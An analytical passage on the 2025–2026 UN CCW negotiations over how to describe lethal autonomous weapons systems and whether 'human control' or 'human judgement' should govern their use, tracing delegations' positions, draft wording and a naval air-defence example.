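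That did not satisfy the states that wanted lethality in the opening sentence. On the afternoon of 31 August 2026, the Chair added "with lethal force" to that sentence and kept B to protect the other side. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the meeting that he needed the phrase to get consensus. Panama and Russia asked what it meant. Russia had wanted lethality in the text, but pointed out that international law does not define "lethal force". The Chair borrowed a definition from criminal law, under which lethal force is force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious injury.

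Ireland and Switzerland then proposed using "force" alone. Norway, Canada, Belgium and Denmark could accept that, although Belgium remarked that any weapon involves force. Belgium had wanted the description to include weapons that are not lethal by nature, such as cyber weapons. Greece considered lethality crucial. The Chair left paragraph 25 out of the formal reading of the draft on 3 September because he was "still doing some thinking on that", according to that day's United Nations transcript.

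The final phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", avoids the undefined term and uses nearly the same words as B. It is also close to Russia's suggestion of "lethal consequences". On 31 August the Chair had resisted describing a result, since nobody knows before an attack whether anyone will die. The words "is capable of" remove that problem because the test becomes whether the system could kill.

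The states that wanted lethality in the description got it into the opening sentence, but this requirement excludes few weapons. Almost any weapon that explodes or fires bullets can kill, including one built to destroy radars. The requirement does exclude systems that cannot kill, perhaps including one that only catches small drones in nets. Russia's original wording could have excluded every attack that damaged only equipment. Russia still joined the consensus, which suggests that it cared more about having lethality in the text than about excluding the weapons its first wording would have removed. But accepting a wider description committed Russia to little, since the report left open whether any binding instrument would follow.

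### What a weapon can do and what it is for

A test based on purpose would have narrowed the description much more. Israel wanted to replace "can" with "is designed to", arguing that weapons law commonly defines weapons by their design and that the CCW's own protocols contain such language. India agreed but did not treat the point as a red line. China went furthest, proposing to cover a system only if it "is designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of an autonomous device that marks or lights up battlefield targets. Such a device might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances, but China did not think this should make it a lethal weapon.

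China's wording would have excluded far more than flares, though flares are a reasonable example. The Harpy is built to destroy radars, and anti-vehicle mines are built to stop vehicles. Both can kill people, but neither is designed primarily to do so. Norway observed that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, which people then use for various purposes, and that a designer's intention is hard to prove. In its view, defining the weapons by what they were designed to do would have limited the description to anti-personnel weapons.

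The Chair answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon. India acknowledged that the phrase "primarily designed to" in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons had led to disagreement, but thought that "designed to" alone would avoid this. Dropping "primarily" might reduce the number of disputes, but a government would still be the main source of evidence about what its own weapon was designed to do.

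The Chair's draft of 31 August said that the components "operate together to identify, select and engage a target", without "can". Ireland noticed that "to" could refer to what the designers intended, which would have brought purpose back into the description. The United Kingdom added that the sentence now conflicted with B, because a description of systems that operate "to" engage with lethal force does not obviously cover a system that its users aim at objects. Russia, Germany, Japan and Canada also wanted "can" back. Israel preferred "to", because it tied the components more clearly to the functions that define the system.

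The words "is capable of" settled whether the description depends on a system's purpose. The Chair explained in his recorded understanding that they govern everything after them, "including the manner of engagement", and that neither design purpose nor primary function matters. He added that the group had considered proposals of that kind and had not adopted them, which makes it harder for a government to argue later that the text implies a purpose test. The opening sentence and B form a single package, so a system that can kill is still covered even if a particular attack killed nobody.

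A capability test covers some defensive weapons. Czechia had asked the group not to automatically cover air defences and vehicle protection systems, but a ship's gun that chooses among incoming missiles by itself probably fits the final description if it can also kill an aircraft's crew. This is easier to accept under a two-tier approach, because the report prohibits only some LAWS. Subparagraph C also leaves states free to change the description. The December draft mentioned only the possible exclusion of certain systems, but by summer 2026 the sentence also mentioned inclusion.

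### Software that recommends targets

Many armed forces now use software that analyses images and signals and proposes targets for a person to approve. This software can identify a target and arguably select one, but if a person has to approve the strike, it does not engage the target without human intervention, so it normally falls outside paragraph 25. Sari draws the same line between autonomous weapons and what the military calls decision-support tools. France told the group that a system falls outside the description if a human does the targeting, though IHL still applies to it.

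The description is harder to apply when human approval is a formality. Suppose an officer receives a new target every minute, sees a map and a confidence score, and presses a button each time. The officer has intervened and has formally determined the specific target. The opening sentence sets no minimum for how much a person must know, or how long they must think, to count as intervening. The report addresses the quality of human decisions in its paragraphs on control, but those apply only to LAWS. A government could therefore use hasty approvals to keep a system outside the description, and so outside the provisions meant to prevent such approvals. It would still have to obey IHL, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets.

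A second difficulty arises if the same software is connected to a weapon and has an automatic mode, so that the system can identify, select and engage targets without anyone's approval. Under the Chair's understanding, that capability makes the system a LAWS even while the operators leave the automatic mode off. The exclusion in subparagraph A instead depends on whether personnel determined the target of an attack. Read literally, the two provisions mean that the same system could meet the description in one attack and not in the next. It would make more sense to treat the system as a LAWS when deciding whether to buy it and how to test it, and to apply the exclusion only to individual attacks, but the Chair's statement did not address this case.

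The description might also cover software that never controls a weapon, if the software is a component of a larger system. Australia said on 31 August that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that pass information to a LAWS, and was open to amendments that made this clearer. Whether the final text excludes these systems depends on what "operating together" means.

### A network that changes from strike to strike

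The drafts from December 2025 and June 2026 used the words "functionally integrated" to connect a weapon with its sensors and computers. The December draft applied the phrase to the whole combination, while the June draft, as quoted in a working paper by Sari (2026), referred to "functionally integrated technological components". Mexico valued the phrase because it showed that the parts did not need to share one physical unit. Russia likewise wanted to cover systems whose sensors, command equipment and weapons were separate. Israel worried that the phrase could bring in outside sources of information that were not part of the weapon. The United States also disliked it, and proposed wording to clarify that the whole system, not each component, had to identify and engage the target.

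The Chair replaced the phrase with "operate together" on 31 August. He said the new words conveyed the same meaning and avoided a term that delegations understood differently and that sounded different in different languages. The United Kingdom preferred the new words, and Israel thought they addressed several of its concerns about breadth.

Sari, writing in October, concluded the opposite, that the new phrase was looser. He took functional integration to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have been part of the system. Things can "operate together" with a much looser connection. The Chair's assurance that the meaning had not changed shows what he intended, but a later reader comparing the drafts might reasonably ask why the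 group changed the words.

Sari's main example is a network of sensors, computers and weapons. On Monday, a drone might detect an artillery piece, a computer at headquarters confirm it, and a loitering munition attack it. On Tuesday, a ground radar might find the next target, a different computer confirm it, and a rocket launcher fire. If nobody chooses the target on either day, each combination seems to fit paragraph 25. But the army could not have listed every combination in advance, and the radar, which is not a weapon, is part of an autonomous weapon on Tuesday but not on Monday.

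This matters for legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Sari suggests that armed forces might have to review sensors and other equipment just because these could feed information to an autonomous weapon. India had a related worry about civilian research. Many components have more peaceful uses than military ones, and India asked for a separate paragraph to protect them.

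Sari goes further and says that, on a literal reading, individual components might meet the description because they are capable of contributing to an attack. That seems to stretch the text, because paragraph 25 requires the combination to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and a radar by itself cannot engage anything. The more plausible problem is deciding how far the system extends once the radar is connected to a launcher.

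A tighter link would also create a loophole. If the system included only the components a launcher needs to fire, an army could argue that the radar and the computer were separate. The launcher alone cannot identify or select a target, so the army would have no autonomous weapon, even though no person had chosen what to attack. The ICRC had this kind of risk in mind when it defended the paragraph on 31 August, while the text still contained "functionally integrated". It wanted the description to stay broad enough "to capture all systems of concern" and opposed any further dilution. Sari accepts that breadth is not necessarily a flaw. An army may have to review a radar that poses little danger if the description is too broad, but a network that chooses its own targets could escape every rule written for autonomous weapons if it is too narrow.

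## Meaningful human control and its rivals, 2013 to 2023

A definition of autonomous weapons determines which machines the rules cover, but not what people must do when using them. Few governments, if any, thought people should have no role. For ten years they argued about how to describe that role, especially whether to call it "control" or "judgement".

### A demand addressed to Britain

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The advocacy group Article 36 welcomed the promise but thought it too vague. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the promise with a British doctrine note from 2011. The note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had considered this legal if the system took proper account of international humanitarian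 law. Someone always sets some of a mission's parameters, so a government could claim human control over an aircraft that then found and attacked targets by itself. Article 36 asked Britain to promise "meaningful human control over individual attacks" instead.

The group attached three requirements to the phrase. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

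The words "over individual attacks" mattered as much as "meaningful". Under IHL, commanders apply distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack. Article 36 (2016) feared that autonomous weapons would lead armed forces to define an attack more broadly. A commander might approve a single "attack" that lasted a week and covered a whole province, during which the weapon carried out dozens of strikes that nobody had assessed separately. Article 36 wanted a new human judgement before a machine went from one attack to the next. But it conceded that one attack can include several strikes on several objects. IHL does not say exactly how large an attack can be, so the strictness of the demand depends on how broadly "attack" is read.

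Some weapons already select their own targets. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for CCW delegates, discussed artillery shells that search an area and strike the first object that matches a programmed profile, such as the heat of a vehicle engine. A tractor or a school bus might also match. The commander decides where the shell will search but cannot control what it hits after firing. If the area is small and the search is short, the commander should know what else is there. Article 36 counted such limits as a form of control, so it was not asking for somebody to steer every weapon until impact. By 2016 it had a general rule that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search means less control.

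### Why states could support an undefined adjective

Article 36 acknowledged that "meaningful" was undefined. It based the phrase on two premises it expected to be widely shared. One was that a machine should not use force without any human control. The other was that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the machine. It followed that humans had to have substantial control. "Meaningful" stood for that threshold, and states were supposed to negotiate where to set it.

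The phrase "meaningful human control" suited governments with very different aims. UNIDIR noted in 2014 that some people took control to mean an operator who watches the system and makes every critical decision, while others thought a reliable and predictable design was enough, even if nobody approved each attack. Many supporters also dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each use of it.

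By April 2018, most states that took a position in the GGE spoke of "human control", according to Human Rights Watch (2018). Some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate", and a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment". Human Rights Watch thought this was enough agreement to start negotiations the next year. But the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) recorded that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law at the April session.

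As long as nobody defined human control, Britain could support the wording and still oppose a treaty. It promised human control in 2013. That same year, it was the only one of 26 countries at the UN Human Rights Council to call existing law sufficient, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*.

Critics called "meaningful" vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states listed the elements of control. It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word sets a general standard, whereas what is "appropriate" depends on the context. UNIDIR added that weapons treaties also leave "unnecessary suffering" undefined. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because states have still needed specific bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, to settle what the phrase rules out.

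### The American case for "judgment"

The United States had its own wording before the campaigners did. Since 2012 the Pentagon's directive has required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that CNAS (2023) called a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the GGE, explained why "judgement" did not mean the same thing as "control".

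Before launching a radar-seeking munition like the Harpy, a commander might study an area, conclude that any radar transmitting there is military and that civilians are far enough away, and limit the search to one hour. The enemy then jams the link, and the munition finds a radar and destroys it. The commander exercised judgement by making a considered decision to use force. But if control means being able to direct or stop the weapon while it operates, the commander had none after the jamming started.

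An operator can also control a weapon while exercising little or no judgement. The American paper describes one who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the weapon recommends. The paper argues that automation can even improve judgement, because an operator with fewer basic tasks has more time to understand the situation. Taking control away from people can also serve their intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and hands back control once the danger has passed.

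The United States' legal argument was that the CCW and its protocols aim to ensure that people use weapons with distinction and proportionality and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, not to increase human control as such. Control over a weapon may help with this, but the United States said it should not be "an end in itself". Commanders must still make the legal judgements when they use an autonomous weapon, and they remain responsible for its use. On this view, a rule about how people operate weapons might forbid the system that would harm the fewest civilians.

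This is largely right as an account of existing law, since IHL has no general rule on how closely an operator must supervise a weapon. Article 36 thought that the law nevertheless assumes some control. Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the attack in certain circumstances, which they cannot do if they are unable to communicate with the weapon. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own paper supports the point with an example of a judgement made at launch going out of date. If the two sides agree on a ceasefire after a commander has authorised a target and before the weapon strikes, the strike becomes an "unintended engagement".

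The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Article 36 would call these limits control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) also found two kinds of control in the American policy, one built into the design and one exercised by a person who can stop an attack. It compared the second kind to an insurance policy in case something goes wrong.

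The two sides were therefore closer than their vocabulary suggests. Both used the officer who presses a button without thinking as an example of what to avoid. They disagreed mainly over whether every attack should require a minimum level of human judgement. The United States held that the right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon, and that less human involvement is sometimes better. Its directive requires designers to allow for judgement but does not specify how much anyone must exercise before a given attack. Human Rights Watch complained that the 2023 revision had missed an opportunity to clarify the phrase.

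In its paper, the United States also opposed new international standards for human-machine interaction in general, arguing that technology would soon make them obsolete. Replacing "control" with "judgement" would probably not have persuaded the United States to accept a binding minimum.

### Control over a weapon's effects

The ICRC started from what the user of a weapon can foresee. A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, exactly what it will strike, when or where. The ICRC was concerned that this makes the effects hard to anticipate and limit. A commander who cannot estimate the effects cannot judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* gives the aim of its May 2021 recommendations as keeping "sufficient human control and judgement" in the use of force, which includes both disputed terms.

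The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons follows from this reasoning, since users cannot limit effects they do not understand. Its proposed ban on targeting people does not follow, because the effects of such weapons can be predictable. For example, a user might know that an autonomous gun will shoot every soldier who enters a minefield. The ICRC would still forbid that gun, partly on the ethical ground that sensors and software should not replace human decisions about life and death. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting the targets, for example to objects that are military by nature, and limiting how long, over what area and on what scale the weapons operate. These limits were meant to let a person exercise judgement and control over a specific attack.

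The ICRC also wanted people to be able to intervene, but did not think supervision would be enough. ICRC (2019) warned that supervisors tend to trust the machine too much, lose track of the situation, and feel less responsible for what happens. Its 2020 joint report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute therefore called for a combination of controls. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which summarises that report, adds that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during use. The American position leaves much more room for such a substitution.

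Paul Scharre of CNAS told Defense One (2021) that the ICRC had taken account of the views of both the campaigners and the US government, and that many states were likely to follow its lead. The ICRC called for binding rules, as the campaigners wanted, and emphasised compliance with the law of war, which the United States could recognise. It was also willing to depart from its own vocabulary, and by November 2026 it was using "meaningful human control" in the title of a public statement, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

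### Two conditions from the philosophy of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define the phrase precisely enough for engineers to use. They borrowed from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons. They treated the weapon as part of that process and derived two conditions it has to meet.

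The first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If different facts would have changed the person's decision, they should also have changed the system's behaviour. Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without mistakes. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy tanks by the weather in its training photographs would have the same fault, even with perfect test scores.

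The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

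Neither condition requires an operator to approve each strike. The person who understands the system could be a designer or a planner, which brings the account close to the American view that the important decisions can be made early. But tracking is a demanding test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of their time could not respond to considerations such as proportionality. A weapon that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would therefore not have been under meaningful human control. They also did not think such control made a system good, since a controlled system could faithfully carry out bad intentions.

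Diplomats included neither of the account's conditions in the GGE's guiding principles of 2019 or the agreed conclusions of its 2022 report. The account would have been hard to negotiate because it refers to "relevant" moral reasons but leaves open whose reasons those are, and much of the disagreement among states was over that question. The phrase "meaningful human control" spread well beyond weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the concept as a principle for AI ethics in general, though more a philosophy of control than a theory that people can act on.

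### "Human-machine interaction" in the GGE's reports

In 2019 the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles, ten of which it had affirmed the year before. The new one, on the role of people, used neither "meaningful human control" nor "judgement". According to the text quoted in *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. This interaction "may take various forms" and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. States should consider "a range of factors", including the operational context, in deciding how much is necessary.

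Any weapon that has a user involves some interaction between a human and a machine, so the term set no minimum level of human involvement. A government that wanted control could take the principle to mean supervision during an attack. The United States explained it using measures from the Pentagon's directive, such as realistic testing, trained personnel and clear displays. The word "control" appears in the principles only in the phrase "responsible chain of human command and control", the ordinary military term for a hierarchy of orders.

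Elsewhere in its 2019 report, the group concluded that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, according to Digital Watch. "Judgement" was the term the United States favoured, but states that wanted "control" could accept the sentence because calling judgement essential does not imply that it is sufficient. The group left the type and degree of human-machine interaction for later discussion.

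The Chair's summary of the 2020 talks listed a more specific duty as a possible basis for consensus. States would ensure that an operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context", including through constraints on the weapon and on how people use it. The GGE on LAWS did not agree on a substantive report that year, and the conclusions it adopted in 2022 mention neither control nor judgement. On the role of people, they only restate the existing legal requirement that the humans responsible for planning and conducting attacks comply with IHL.

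The 2023 report was more practical. Its limits on targets, duration and scope resemble the ICRC's recommendations, and a government could accept a time limit without agreeing that it was a form of "control". States could agree on such measures more easily than on the principle behind them, at least while each state could decide for itself how strict the limits should be.

### An air defence system with seconds to react

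Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 14 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres per second. The crew has 20 seconds before it hits. If four missiles arrive together and an officer has to approve each shot, that leaves five seconds per missile, including the time the gun needs. The ship therefore has a gun with an automatic mode, which the crew switches on when they expect an attack. The gun then fires at fast objects approaching the ship while an operator watches and can stop it.

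The table applies each standard to this gun. It includes a stricter version of meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to critics such as the philosopher Peter Asaro. That version requires a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it starts.

| Standard | Is the automatic mode acceptable? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control (Article 36) | Probably | Switching it on counts as the positive action; the crew knows what the sensors react to and what else is nearby; the period is short |
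| Stricter version (Asaro and others) | Only if the whole raid counts as one attack | An operator decides to engage the raid just before the gun fires |
| Appropriate human judgement (United States) | Yes | The gun reliably picks out incoming projectiles; the crew is trained and can switch it off; the expected civilian harm is not excessive |
| Control over effects (ICRC) | Yes, within limits | The targets are military by nature; time and area are limited; no civilians are present; people can intervene in time |
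| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | If the gun responds to the right features | It can tell a missile from an airliner; somebody responsible understands when it might fail |

The United States cited such systems, including Phalanx and Patriot, as cases where less human involvement might be more appropriate. Article 36 wanted governments to explain how they kept ships' guns under control, not to ban them, and complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on setting the limits. But governments that owned such guns had some reason to be nervous about the word. UNIDIR relayed Scharre's observation that many uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the CCW in May 2014. Working at "human speed", as Grounded Curiosity suggested autonomous systems may have to, would also defeat the purpose of this gun.

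The operator's ability to stop the gun is a limited safeguard. With 20 seconds available, the operator can probably prevent a second mistake but not the first. Patriot batteries have accidentally shot down friendly aircraft, and the lesson in the American paper was that better training and procedures could prevent many such failures. The accidents also support the ICRC's warning about relying on supervision. Most of the protection has to come from decisions made before the missile appears, such as where the ship is and when the crew turns on the automatic mode.

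If the crew left that mode on for a month in a strait under a busy airline route, Article 36 and the ICRC would object to the length of time and the civilians nearby. The United States might also find the risk excessive, but only after weighing it against the military advantage, since its standard sets no fixed limit. If an army put similar software on a vehicle that hunted soldiers on land, the ICRC's standard would prohibit it outright, while the American standard would not rule it out in principle. The standards differ much more over these uses than over a gun that shoots down missiles at sea.

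## From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The rolling text used both "control" and "judgement", so neither the campaigners nor the United States had to give up their term. States then argued for almost two years about how to combine the two words.

According to Digital Watch, the draft of 8 November 2024 prohibited the use of LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". "Context-appropriate" let the amount of control vary with the situation, as the United States had long wanted. But if the prohibition had become law, an attack without enough control would have been illegal even if it harmed no civilians.

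In 2025 the Chair asked states whether IHL always requires direct human control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control before the system starts selecting. His questions appear in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS made "context-appropriate human judgement and control" a positive requirement instead of part of a ban. The Chair also moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to LAWS, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move suited governments that denied that existing law required human control, but they now worried that they would be accepting a new legal standard. The order of "judgement" and "control" had been reversed since 2024, which made little difference because "human" still applied to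 both.

UNODA lists a further rolling text of 5 June 2026 and a draft report of 7 July. By then the phrase no longer included "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph dealt with context. Human judgement and control were now "needed" to uphold compliance with international law, though the draft added that this did not mean constant direct control. The wording on compliance made control a means of complying with the law. A government whose attack complied with IHL could therefore argue that it had, by definition, used enough control. Australia took this view in the last week of talks, telling the group that control and human judgement were "not a distinct legal obligation" but a way of complying with IHL.

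### Which word "human" applied to

In August 2026 the Chair suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgement". Delegates debated it on 1 September with three related paragraphs, which most of them treated as a package. Paragraph 35 allowed the use of LAWS only in accordance with applicable international law, and 36 contained the new phrase. Paragraph 37 covered the circumstances that affect how people exercise control, and 38 listed practical measures. (Deletions later moved the list up to paragraph 36.)

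Israel welcomed the change. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, its delegate said that "human judgment and control", presented as a single concept, could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel thought people could exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the limits they set for a mission or the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously.

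The United Kingdom had another reason. Portugal had said that morning that control must be inherently human. The British delegate replied that "human mechanisms of control are only one facet" of the controls that compliance with IHL may require. On this view, the judgement had to be human, but not every control did. For example, an army might program a munition to stay within a ten-kilometre square and to abort if its camera recognises a bus. Both features control the weapon, although nobody operates them during the flight.

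Pakistan disagreed. It pointed out that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that no other actor could do so. If the text put "human" only before "judgment", readers might conclude that "a machine could control itself". Finland's statement, a few speakers later, gave this worry some support. Its delegate argued that people cannot always stop an attack, and said that a LAWS has "onboard intelligence and self-control" that can abort one.

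Pakistan and Sri Lanka also wanted "judgement" to come first, because judgement determines what the law requires and control carries it out. Japan agreed about the order but supported the new wording anyway. Belgium and Norway objected that they had already conceded ground by accepting "human judgement and control". Belgium had started from "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the Chair to link "human" to both nouns, which would have answered Pakistan without restoring the old order.

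Several states accepted the new phrase because the next sentence began by saying that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly". Greece preferred the old wording but was satisfied that this sentence made the control human. Canada would accept the change only if the sentence stayed. Panama wanted to keep human control so that someone would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and it could support the paragraph with an amendment from Ireland. China called human control the core of the provision and asked to restore the old phrase.

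### Deciding before launch and acting afterwards

The rest of that sentence caused more trouble than the word order. It allowed people to exercise control indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with IHL.

Pakistan called this a question of grammar "with large consequences", because a commander who decided in good faith that an attack would be lawful would satisfy the paragraph, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway had the same concern. Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, so people may have to reconsider when circumstances change. Israel feared the opposite, that the clause would require a human decision about each use. It said that IHL does not demand such a decision and that requiring one contradicted the idea of indirect control.

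Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which would "contradict the very notion of autonomy". It gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return and suggested deleting the reference to the whole operation.

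Norway read the Irish text differently. In its view, if the law requires a new judgement at some point, somebody must be able to apply it to the weapon then, but nobody has to watch the weapon all the time. This is a reasonable answer to Singapore, though the words "throughout the operation" could naturally be read more strictly. The ICRC, which had long focused on control over a weapon's effects, also denied that IHL necessarily requires direct control over the weapon.

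Pakistan thought a proposal the United States had made that morning was close to Ireland's, because both referred to people giving effect to their judgements. Pakistan said the difference was between care and capacity. Suppose a commander checks a valley at noon, finds no civilians, and sends a munition to hunt tanks there for six hours. Refugees enter the valley at three. The commander's check at noon may have fulfilled a duty to act with care, but a duty to keep the capacity to act would have required the army either to have a way to call the munition back or to make the search short enough for the noon assessment to remain valid.

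The American delegate later proposed a partial solution to this problem, a measure to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", but only "to the extent feasible". An army whose munition had no communication link could say that cancelling was not feasible. The proposal did not specify whether the army should have bought a munition with a link.

After two evenings of informal talks that week, the Chair issued a revised draft on 3 September. He said many delegations could accept the paragraph on control but some still had concerns. When he presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting the following week, he said it contained a requirement for control and human judgement and specified how people exercise them. His speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

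Before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The Chair asked whether anyone else wished to speak on the matter, and nobody did.

### A list that was neither mandatory nor optional

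Paragraph 38 gave the phrase most of its practical content. Its measures included:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of the legal obligations
- the ability to limit the types of targets, and the duration, area and scale of the operation
- no substantial change to the mission's parameters unless a human makes or authorises it
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in time

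States disagreed about whether an army had to take all of these measures. The ICRC, Belgium and Bangladesh wanted them to be obligatory. The ICRC argued that the list was already a minimum, because it set no maximum area or duration and in places required only that users "can" do something. Israel wanted the opening words to say that measures "can include, where appropriate, the following". Canada and Australia also rejected a list that would apply in full to every case.

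The Chair's opening words described the measures as neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever". Pakistan would have preferred an obligation but accepted the wording. "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either", its delegate said. This is deliberate constructive ambiguity. If an army fields a weapon it cannot switch off, it can describe the ability to do so as only an example of a measure, while its critics can describe it as a commitment.

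The United States suggested a clearer distinction between measures it considered always necessary under IHL (a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm) and those that would depend on feasibility (deactivation and intervention). It also thought the draft too weak in saying that users "can" limit a weapon's effects. The American delegate pointed out that people must actually limit the effects as far as the law requires, not just be able to.

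### What "traceable" and "explainable" meant

Another paragraph dealt with how well people understand the weapon. The draft under discussion on 2 September called for LAWS to identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable way, and for their functioning and effects to be "predictable, explainable and traceable". The Chair called these terms "the abilities".

Suppose an autonomous munition destroys an ambulance. If the munition was predictable, the commander could estimate beforehand what it might attack, and if it was reliable, it usually behaved as expected. Traceability would let investigators reconstruct what happened, for instance from stored data, and explainability would let them find out why the software mistook the ambulance for a military vehicle. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, Pakistan argued that nobody can judge a weapon's anticipated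 effects unless its behaviour is predictable and reliable, or establish individual responsibility afterwards without traceability and explainability.

Russia said it still did not understand what the concepts meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define them, but would not accept text that only mentioned them. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" if they were qualified by a word such as "adequate". It had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which it said were not terms of IHL, had no common interpretation, and left weapon designers unsure what to do. Israel also found those two terms unclear, and worried that "predictable" effects implied more certainty than the law requires.

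The complaint was fair in the case of "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, the British delegate explained that the word does not generally refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. In technical usage it means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. The United Kingdom therefore saw traceability as closely related to explainability and suggested keeping only explainability. Pakistan and Brazil had connected traceability with accountability. India used tracing in a third sense in the speech in which it objected to "traceable", asking for "proper tracing and record keeping" to stop weapons from reaching terrorists.

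The case against "predictable" was weaker. Türkiye argued that no learning system can be absolutely predictable, and France similarly argued that none can be completely explained. Both wanted to add "adequately" or a similar word, as did Australia, Singapore and Japan. Norway thought a good-faith reader would not take "predictable" to mean certain, but was willing to consider the addition. Ireland considered all the terms well understood in several disciplines and wanted them in the report so that later negotiators could develop them.

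Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed a way to avoid the labels. It observed that other paragraphs already contained most of the substance, since anticipating a weapon's effects amounts to predicting them and testing helps to establish reliability. Traceability was covered least elsewhere in the draft, so the university suggested adding a requirement that an engineer could follow without a definition of "traceable": states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned.

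On 3 September the Chair kept the four disputed terms and added an explanation of what they required. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report contains none of them. The Chair's account of the report refers instead to a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood". This requirement preserves part of the purpose of predictability and explainability, but it does not create a duty to keep logs of what a weapon did.

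Unclear language was therefore only part of the problem. China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" because it thought they interfered with states' sovereign jurisdiction, and no definition could have resolved that objection. The United States said that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. Russia offered to define the terms, but at the preparatory meeting a week later it said it saw no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions on these weapons. India is the best example of a state that objected to particular words, since it would have accepted two of the four.

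### What changed between the summer draft and September

The table compares provisions in the summer 2026 draft with what happened to them by the end of the talks.

| Provision | Main objections | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LAWS should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Unclear terms (Russia, India, Israel); sovereignty (China); no such duty in IHL (United States) | Gone from the adopted report |
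| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Repeats existing bans (United States); "anticipated" adds a new standard (Israel) | Still in the draft of 3 September |
| No manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer of LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | IHL mainly governs use (Türkiye, India); contradicts legal reviews (Russia); needs exceptions (South Korea) | Chair deleted it on 3 September |
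| No substantial change to mission parameters without a human | Implies constant control (China); lawful updates may need no human (Israel) | Still in the text on 4 September |
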